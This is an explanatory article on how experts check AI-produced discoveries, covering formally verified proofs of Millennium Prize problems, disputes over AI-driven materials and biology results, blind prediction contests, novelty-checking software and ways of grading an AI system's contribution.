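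On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of both C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in finite time while its total energy stays finite.

This resolves the official problem if the proof is correct, but it doesn't show that A is false, because A concerns a fluid with no force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a breakdown can occur without a force. Hindustan Times reported a few days later that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

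The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that OpenAI put the Lean code for its proof in a public repository, so anyone can run the formal check. Quanta Magazine reported at the time that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with OpenAI's paper and found that they don't always contain the same argument. One difference is in a lemma (an intermediate result) about an equation whose solution depends on a known function F. The lemma limits how sharply the solution can vary, given how sharply F varies. Mathematicians measure this with derivatives. The first derivative is a function's rate of change, the second is the rate of change of the first, and so on. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the code uses m + 5.

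The extra derivative comes from a difference between the paper's calculation and the code's. Both split F into waves and add up their contributions, but the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in the code. The waves are two-dimensional, so any power above two makes the sum finite, and either calculation should work.

The code's version of the lemma is weaker than the paper's because it assumes more about F. This doesn't affect the theorem, since Lean accepted the rest of the argument with the weaker version. But if another mathematician cites the paper's stronger version in a later proof, they will be relying on a lemma that Lean hasn't checked.

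Elsewhere in the proof, the paper and the code limit the effect of the fluid's pressure in different ways, and arrive at inequalities that are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues described their concerns about both passages to Astra, which identified the same discrepancies in a little over three minutes per passage. This suggests that AI could speed up the comparison of paper and code, although a person still has to confirm what it finds.

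Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

That reply is plausible, and in its repository OpenAI promises only formalisations of the paper's "results". But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and referees would have to read the other as they would the proof in any paper.

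### Yang–Mills: a dispute over the statement

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that mathematicians can construct it rigorously without approximations, and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of existence only.

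OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to recruit experts to examine the proof. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the four people he recruited: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe also co-founded the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, and he and the physicist Edward Witten wrote the official description of the problem.

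On 10 November, the group said it was satisfied that OpenAI's model had proved existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked whether the Lean formalisation matched the problem. They published the formalisation, about a million lines of code, but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They therefore relied on Lean to check the logic and on their own expertise to check the meaning of the statement.

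This division of labour is sensible, but experts can disagree about the statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI proved a kind of existence that the official description rules out. To construct the theory, mathematicians typically begin with approximations in a finite box and let the box grow. A *compactness* argument shows that some sequence of these approximations settles down to a limit, but not that every sequence leads to the same limit. For instance, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never settle down, but taking every second number gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where we start.

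Jaffe and Witten wrote that they "specifically exclude" proofs of existence by compactness unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper released with the code acknowledges that the work doesn't prove that there is a mass gap or that the limit is unique.

The group's judgement carries some weight because Jaffe helped write the rule. But the exception in the rule matters more than who wrote it. The group would have to show which properties of the limit OpenAI's proof establishes and why those are enough. Running Lean again can't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which theorem the problem asks for.

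Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in an Economist article republished by Mint, though he guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off. He could call it a milestone without believing that it solves half of the prize problem.

The decision to hold back the written proof also drew criticism. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), also by Woit, reports that a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results called for the details to be made public immediately. Within hours of the code's release, other people began using AI agents to produce their own explanations of the proof.

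Later in November, Gross's group released the 1,147 pages that Woit describes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The pages also cover the theory of quarks and a further theory that OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit points out that this last theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. Lean can't detect a misleading description like this, because a theorem can be correct even when its importance is exaggerated in the announcement. Woit says the group's assessments of this additional material are still very incomplete.

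### Riemann: the most thorough check

Unlike OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the Riemann proof had no readable paper that the code could disagree with, so experts had to judge the proof by the code alone.

According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after checking that the formal statement expresses the problem correctly, the code compiles, the theorem in the code matches the formal statement, and the proof is valid. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' joint statement.

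Mint reports that the communities checked the proof with Lean's official kernel, two other checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and further tools written in different programming languages. Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and in principle a malicious one could tamper with the check, so the communities exported the finished proof as plain data, which can't run anything, and checked that.

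Andrew Sutherland, the MIT researcher who verified the proof on his own computer, kept a public log of his tests. The table shows the status of those tests on or around 22 November, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile every file | All 175,187 compiled without errors |
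| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Rebuild the proof on an isolated machine | Identical, byte for byte, across 61.5 billion bytes |
| Check the export with con-leche | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| Check the export with nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Check the files with lean4lean, written in Lean | All accepted, five of them after he raised a limit on computation |
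| Check with Lean's official kernel | Every file accepted separately; two further runs unfinished |

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem in the code is Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and tested whether he could use it to derive statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal statement contained a subtle mistake, at least some of these derivations would probably fail.

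The certified code also proves a generalised version of the original hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. It doesn't cover every kind of L-function, so the broadest forms of the hypothesis remain open.

After these checks, a logical error in the proof is very unlikely. It would have to get past several independent programs, two of which have proofs of their own reliability.

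The code has since become much easier to study. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece from early December, reports that people have shortened it from 17 million lines to 300,000, and that an extremely compressed version has 76,000. It adds that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are beginning to understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had posted a draft explanation of the proof's methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

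### Is a proof that nobody understands a finished discovery?

When Alpöge announced the proof, he couldn't fully explain it. He admitted in a footnote to his four-page note that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called releasing a proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous", as Hindustan Times reports.

*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, recalls a 1994 essay that supports Conrad's side of the argument. In it, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand mathematics, not by producing a quota of theorems. By that standard, the Riemann proof had achieved very little in November. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the approach to strip-mining.

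This objection is especially strong for the Riemann hypothesis because hardly anyone doubted it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. They hoped that a proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere. For example, a certificate of correctness doesn't show which parts of the argument depend on special features of Dirichlet L-functions, which a mathematician would need to know to extend the result to other L-functions.

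On the other hand, a correct proof is useful even if nobody understands it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but his guarantee that it always works depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which was then an assumption. The guarantee no longer depends on an assumption, and the same is true of many other theorems that begin with the words "if the Riemann hypothesis holds".

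Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, teaches his students that understanding is the goal, but he still defended Alpöge. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that "now the work on RH can begin". Borrowing the image of a library that contains every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

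Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thinks Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible explanation before releasing the proof, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That would have spared other mathematicians a lot of work, but it would also have delayed their access to the proof, and they made rapid progress once they had it. Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary when somebody finds a simpler one.

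The proof seems to settle whether the hypothesis is true without fully explaining why. Both matter, but while an evaluator can already certify the result, explaining it will take much longer, and somebody has to do it. Calegari has proposed that journals give more weight to exposition, ideas and context, which would give mathematicians a reason to do this work even though an AI system proved the theorem first.

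### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

The institute's prize rules require a correct proof to be published in a qualifying outlet, such as a respected refereed journal, and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. At least two years must also pass after publication. The institute's scientific advisory board can then set up a special advisory committee of experts to examine the solution. The institute also decides who deserves the credit.

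These rules suit proofs that people check by reading. The wait gives experts time to study a proof, and general acceptance suggests that many of them have done so without finding a mistake. Lean can now do much of this checking in days, but it can't settle a disagreement like the one over the Yang–Mills statement. The wait also gives experts time to raise such disagreements.

The institute defended its approach on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that their principles, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid. It also said that the unhurried pace of the process is valuable.

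In the update, the institute called the announcement of a "formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance, but expected that a rigorous human understanding would be hard to reach. It referred only to "claims" that somebody had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and it didn't mention the Yang–Mills result.

OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. For the Riemann hypothesis, a note and an archive of code on a personal website almost certainly don't count as publication in a qualifying outlet, so the two-year wait probably hasn't begun. If a journal published a full account in June 2027, the institute could consider it in June 2029 at the earliest. The institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he had posted in 2002 and 2003.

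## How do experts check an AI discovery in the natural sciences?

No software can verify a discovery about nature the way Lean verifies a mathematical proof. King (2026) explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that mathematicians establish a claim by proof, while empirical science depends on experiments. A computer can confirm that a biologist calculated an average correctly, but not that the cells in the dish were the right kind. Claims such as Anthropic's that Claude helped discover an enzyme system therefore need laboratory evidence.

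Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models* that two explanations can fit every existing observation, and that an apparent anomaly may be a measurement error. Experts therefore ask what stage the evidence for a discovery has reached.

### The ladder of evidence

Suppose an AI system proposes that an existing drug reduces scarring in the liver. The evidence could build up in five steps.

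1. The hypothesis is plausible. It fits what biologists know about the drug, but a language model can write a convincing rationale for a false idea too.
2. It agrees with existing data. Patients who took the drug for something else have less scarring, for example, though they may also be younger or drink less.
3. An experiment by the same team succeeds. The team can now compare treated and untreated tissue, but it may have made a mistake or reported only its best attempt.
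4. Another laboratory gets the same result. A contaminated batch of cells in the first laboratory is now an unlikely explanation.
5. The claim survives rival explanations. If the drug reduces scarring only because it poisons every cell in the sample, it is useless as a treatment, so somebody has to check that the healthy cells stay healthy.

A careful team looks for rival explanations from the start, because two laboratories can misread the same result in the same way. A failed replication is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues list a wrong theory, a measurement error and a departure from the protocol among the possible causes of a contradictory result.

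### How experts graded Kosmos

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, works mainly on the first two steps. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and writing reports. For the paper *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, who include the system's developers, asked expert scientists to grade its work.

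They chose three reports that they considered representative and extracted 102 statements. The graders read the reports but didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They marked each statement "supported", "refuted" or "unsure", under different rules for each type:

- For a data analysis, the grader analysed the dataset afresh. The statement was supported if this reproduced its central idea, even with slightly different numbers, and refuted if it didn't.
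- For a statement about the literature, the grader looked for published evidence. One obviously wrong part was enough to refute it, but a statement could pass if some parts had support and others were inconclusive.
- For an interpretation, the grader judged whether it followed logically from the report, and had to assume that the background information was correct.

If a grader was unsure because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer. This is reasonable, but it means some graders judged a clearer statement than the one Kosmos wrote.

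| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

(The counts are worked out from the published percentages and the total of 102.)

Kosmos was much better at calculating than at interpreting the results. In one dataset, a type of fat made up 31% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30% in warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this difference as the animals adapting their cell membranes to the cold. The grader rejected this because such a small difference might not matter, and because the figure for untreated mice was in between. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

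The 57.9% accuracy for interpretations is based on only 19 of them, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The 57.9% also leaves out mistakes caused by a faulty analysis, since graders assumed the background was right. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis and one interpretation, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about half.

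"Supported" is also a weaker term than it sounds. For a data analysis, it means that another person got the same answer from the same data, which is only the second step of the ladder.

### Could it be chance?

A pattern in a dataset can be a coincidence. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked for this in three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random picks from the same data.

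Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. The four cell lines with complete data showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong. Kosmos had also proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts the response of breast cancer cells. OGT did no better than many random genes, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes equalled.

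The last hypothesis was a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked 248 patients by risk better than 98% of random scores did, but 37% of random scores showed an equally large difference in risk.

Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as well supported, the 12-gene score as uncertain and the DNA-repair hypothesis as false. Their method is good, but two of these verdicts are too firm. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would happen by chance one time in 12. Four cell lines are therefore too few to support or refute the DNA-repair hypothesis.

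The problem with CDO1 is that Kosmos had about 20,000 human genes to choose from. Since 0.39% of 20,000 is 78, dozens of others would probably have done just as well. Kosmos may have had good reasons from the literature for choosing this one. To find out, somebody would have to test CDO1 on cells that Kosmos hadn't analysed, but Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused its datasets.

### A-Lab and the missing new materials

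On 29 November 2023, the journal *Nature* published two papers that seemed to show AI predicting new materials and making them. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals. It identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable, meaning they shouldn't break down into other compounds.

The other paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. AI models proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The laboratory then fired X-rays at each product to produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target. If the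 target made up no more than half of the product, A-Lab tried another recipe.

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London re-examined the published patterns. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

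| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| A known compound has the same atoms in a less orderly arrangement, and nothing rules it out | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem is easiest to see in Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The magnesium and nickel atoms alternate in a fixed order in the predicted material, but are scattered at random over the same positions in a family of materials chemists have studied for years. The ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and A-Lab's pattern didn't have one.

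The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to the known material. It is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A random mixture falls in between, in proportion to how much nickel it contains. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203:

share of nickel = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ should be nickel, so an ordinary random mixture explains the measurement.

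In other cases, X-rays could hardly have shown whether a compound was new. Five of the compounds are related to the pigment Naples yellow. One of these was supposed to be new because its tin and antimony atoms were in a particular order. But X-rays distinguish atoms by their number of electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. They didn't need definitive fits, because if a known material explains the evidence equally well, nobody has shown that the sample is new.

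The formal reply came more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and referees reviewed this work. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and found four inconclusive. The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", although a summary line in the PubMed Central copy still refers to 41 novel compounds.

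The correction can be reconciled with the criticism. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. Leeman and colleagues regard most of those disordered versions as known materials. A-Lab could therefore have met this standard for most of its targets without discovering anything new.

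The A-Lab team and its critics still disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues considered half of the fits they examined too poor to rely on. The A-Lab team replies that in all 36 confirmed cases, no satisfactory fit is possible without the target compound. Checking for a fit without the target compound is the right kind of test because it compares the claim with alternative explanations, and it should have come before the announcement.

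GNoME's predictions have received similar criticism. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of them and noticed the same neglect of disorder. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, welcomed the approach but found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Google DeepMind said it stood by its paper.

A 2025 review, *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery*, reports that independent laboratories have validated under 5% of GNoME's structures. The real share is probably far lower, since 5% of the 380,000 structures would be 19,000 materials, and Google DeepMind counted 736 in 2023, or about 0.2%. The other predictions may still be correct, but nobody has confirmed them by making the materials.

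### Blind prediction

The A-Lab dispute was about data that everyone had already seen, whereas in a blind prediction the predictors can't see the answer. The best-known example is CASP, a contest in which researchers have competed every two years since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. The organisers of CASP find proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not published, or will soon determine. They give the contestants only the amino acid sequences and a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, without knowing which team made which prediction.

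The main score is the global distance test (GDT). The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and work out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is their average, 85. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Outsiders could trust AlphaFold 2's result months before the company released the program's code, because they could compare the predictions with the correct answers.

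A blind test such as CASP gives stronger evidence than a review after the fact. The A-Lab team replaced some of its predicted structures with disordered ones when the originals didn't fit, but a CASP contestant can't revise a prediction after seeing the answer. CASP also scores failures, whereas a reviewer usually sees only the results a team chose to write up. Because the answers are unpublished, they can't have been in a system's training data. However, a high score shows only that a system predicts this kind of protein well, and doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do.

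Other fields could copy CASP if they regularly produce new results, agree on how to score predictions against them, and have someone to keep the results secret until the predictions are in. Chemists have held blind tests of predicted crystal structures for small molecules since 1999. Materials scientists could ask AI systems to predict which compounds a set of recipes will produce, and what their X-ray patterns will look like, before a laboratory tries the recipes. Geneticists could do the same for the effects of switching off particular genes. Blind tests would be much harder in fields like cosmology or evolutionary biology, where a decisive new observation may take decades to arrive.

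Mitchener and colleagues tried something similar with Kosmos. They gave it chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice before the researchers who took the measurements had released their findings. Kosmos reached the same main conclusion, that the cells were probably recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates of how much 15 substances had changed matched the researchers' almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The shared conclusion is more impressive than the matching estimates, because two competent analyses of the same data should produce nearly the same numbers. But unlike CASP, which reports every entry, Mitchener and colleagues chose which discoveries to present.

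### A drug for liver scarring

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver, and published the results in 2025. The system suggested drugs that act on three kinds of protein that help switch genes on and off.

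The laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, which are tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from cells. Drugs aimed at two of the three kinds of protein reduced the signs of scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already prescribe for a rare type of lymphoma.

Scientists outside Google confirmed that some of the suggested drugs reduce scarring in Stanford's organoids. This meets the third step of the ladder but not yet the fourth, because Peltz's laboratory ran the original experiment and worked with Google researchers on the study. The result doesn't show that the drugs would help patients, since an organoid has no blood supply and can't reveal side effects in the rest of the body. Three suggestions are also too few to show how often the system is right.

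### Degrees of independence

A check can be only partly independent. One of Kosmos's hypotheses was that certain brain cells become vulnerable with age because they lose the enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal hidden from the brain's immune cells. Mitchener and colleagues used their own AI data analyst to test the claim several times on the same data, and they looked for the same pattern in mouse data from another research group. Both checks supported the claim, although the effect was smaller in the other group's data.

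Another group's data is much better evidence than repeated runs of the same AI model. If the model misreads a column in a table, another copy of it may well make the same mistake, so ten runs that agree may be little better evidence than one. Yang and colleagues likewise hold that agreement within a model isn't enough to establish a scientific claim. The same problem arises when reviewers use the AI model that produced a result to help them judge it.

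| Check | What it shared with the original work | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's AI analyst repeats a Kosmos analysis | Data, company and AI tools | A misreading that the AI tends to repeat |
| Nusrat and Nusrat test Kosmos's genes | Data | A coincidence in those samples |
| Leeman and colleagues re-examine A-Lab's patterns | Measurements | A fault in the samples or the instrument |
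| Mitchener and colleagues use another group's mouse data | The team that made the claim | A choice of data or method that favours the claim |
| Peltz's laboratory tests the co-scientist's drugs | Collaboration with the developer | A peculiarity of that laboratory's organoids |

Checking a result with a different method can be more useful than having other people repeat the same test. If another laboratory had repeated the X-ray test on A-Lab's tin and antimony compound, it would have got the same ambiguous pattern. A-Lab's own team could have learned more by using a technique that tells the two elements apart.

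## Is the result new, and how much of it did the AI do?

An evaluator has to search earlier work, because a correct result may already have been published without anyone on the project knowing. Even if the result is new, the people who ran the AI system may have supplied its best ideas, so the evaluator also has to reconstruct how it was produced.

### New to whom?

A result is new to the model if it wasn't in the training data or in anything the model read while working on the problem. It is new to the literature if nobody had published it. Importance is separate from both and depends on what other people can do with the result. A model that rediscovers a forgotten theorem from the 1970s may have reasoned brilliantly, but mathematicians gain little from it. The product of two 50-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before is new to the literature but of no interest.

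In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains an online list of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the executive deleted his post. The mistake is easy to make, because a problem can be listed as open when the person who keeps the list hasn't come across the solution. Finding those papers was useful, but it is evidence of GPT-5's ability to search the literature rather than to prove new theorems.

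In May 2026 Bloom co-authored a paper verifying that an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. His endorsement was more credible because he had rejected the earlier claim.

Other projects now look for earlier solutions before announcing a result. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, on 700 open problems. An AI system first checked the answers and searched for earlier solutions, and human experts then judged whether the remaining answers were correct and new.

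### Software that checks novelty

Some AI systems propose research ideas by the hundred, far more than experts could compare with the literature by hand, so their designers build in automatic checks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven of these checks on 1,060 research proposals in four datasets:

- 400 disguised copies. An AI model rewrote each of 100 recent papers as a proposal in four ways, from a light rewording to a version that starts from a different theory. A check should reject them.
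- 400 ideas that researchers later realised. An AI model proposed them from earlier papers, and each has at least one contribution that somebody went on to publish. A check should accept them.
- 160 proposals based on papers whose peer reviewers had objected that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. A check should find that earlier paper.
- 100 hybrids, each a new idea with one old contribution added. A check should accept the idea and name the source of the old part.

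Each check compared a proposal with a list of earlier papers. Liu and colleagues tested each disguised copy twice, once with the original paper on the list and once without it. The copy counted as new in the second run, so a good check should have changed its verdict. Liu and colleagues dropped 20 copies whose lists were too short. The table also includes ClaimNov, a check they designed themselves.

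| Check | Copies rejected, original on the list (of 380) | Copies rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
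| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter from Si and colleagues caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. False alarms matter a lot when most ideas are new. If 100 of a system's 1,000 proposals were copies, then at the rates in the table, the AI Scientist's check would reject all 100 copies and about 466 new ideas, so about four out of five rejections would be wrong. CoI-Agent's check would reject about 97 copies and 34 new ideas.

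The results for ScholarEval, ResearchAgent and AI Scientist-v2 are less reliable because these systems don't issue a verdict in this form, so Liu and colleagues had to choose the rule for them.

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into claims and looks for earlier work on each. It accepted 91 of the 100 hybrids, while CoI-Agent accepted 76. This approach seems right, since most good papers contain something old. But its lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals isn't statistically clear. Liu and colleagues also tested it only on AI research, and the same AI model wrote the proposals and gave the final verdicts.

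The checks matched human reviewers poorly. Si and colleagues' filter identified the reviewer's paper in 47% of the 160 disputed cases, but it also rejected about 80% of the proposals, including most of those the conference had accepted. ClaimNov identified the paper in 21% of cases, and a simple search for the most similar paper did so in 37%. The checks often missed the right paper on a list of only 20, so their failure to find a similar paper among millions is weak evidence that none exists. An evaluator should treat "no earlier work found" as a reason to ask specialists.

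### Grading the AI's contribution

*Autonomy* is the share and importance of the work that the AI did without human direction. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades whole projects from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the AI system completes routine research without them. At L2 the AI system does substantial work, but people check it and decide which directions to continue. At L3 the system makes most of those decisions. The survey places current systems at L2. Software that goes from idea to finished manuscript is still at L2 if a person has to check whether the manuscript is good.

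A single level for a whole project can obscure who did what, because a researcher may write the key definition alone and leave the calculations to an AI agent. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has a similar five-level scale but allows different levels for different tasks in one project. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) grades each stage of a mathematical project separately.

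| Stage | Least AI involvement | In between | Most AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People supply a precise problem | The AI system turns a broad aim into a specific problem | The AI system finds the problem and explains why it matters |
| Solving it | A researcher sends one prompt or a few | The researcher and the AI system exchange ideas at length | Agents work in an automated loop with tools and tests |
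| Writing it up | People write or thoroughly reorganise the account | Authors revise an AI draft | The AI system writes the final version |

They grade checking on its own scale, which runs from no complete check, through checks by the authors and by an independent expert, to formal verification. Keeping this scale separate prevents the common mistake of confusing who checked a result with who produced it. If an AI system supplied the crucial lemma and a mathematician then checked it, the lemma is verified but still came from the AI system.

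Tian and Narayanan advise against stating the AI system's contribution as a percentage. The system may have written only one page of a 40-page proof, or 2.5% of the text, but that page may prove a lemma that mathematicians had failed to prove for 20 years, which was perhaps the hardest part of the work. They would rather have authors name the important components and explain where each came from.

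*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) grades the human contribution by asking what the best AI system of the day could have produced without it. Category A is work the system could have produced by itself, category B is work that needed human direction at identifiable points, and category C is work that was beyond AI systems from the choice of question onwards. With this method, reviewers don't have to trust the authors' account. But it is hard to find out what a system could have done alone, especially when the attempt costs millions of dollars.

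The word "autonomous" can also mislead when it describes only one stage of the work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes a paper whose mathematics Aletheia produced without human intervention, although the research team had set the task. In the same month, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) reported no generally accepted case of an AI system making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow computational searches. Its standard for discovery depends on what the system starts with. A system given all existing mathematics must produce something beyond it, while a system given only the axioms would be making discoveries even if it rediscovered known theorems.

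### What a provenance record must contain

A *provenance record* is a log of who or what chose the problem, supplied the ideas, ran the work and corrected the errors. King includes complete provenance among the safeguards that AI scientists need. Tian and Narayanan expect the detailed records of AI-assisted work to include code, computational certificates, intermediate results and the history of the interaction with the AI system. To grade autonomy from such a record, an evaluator would need at least:

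- the original instructions, and an explanation of how people chose the problem
- the exact model and harness, and the papers, notes and websites the model could read
- every prompt and reply, with dates, including prompts that another AI system wrote
- each point where a person dropped an approach, passed on a result or pointed out a mistake
- the failed attempts, because choosing one success from a thousand outputs is also a human contribution

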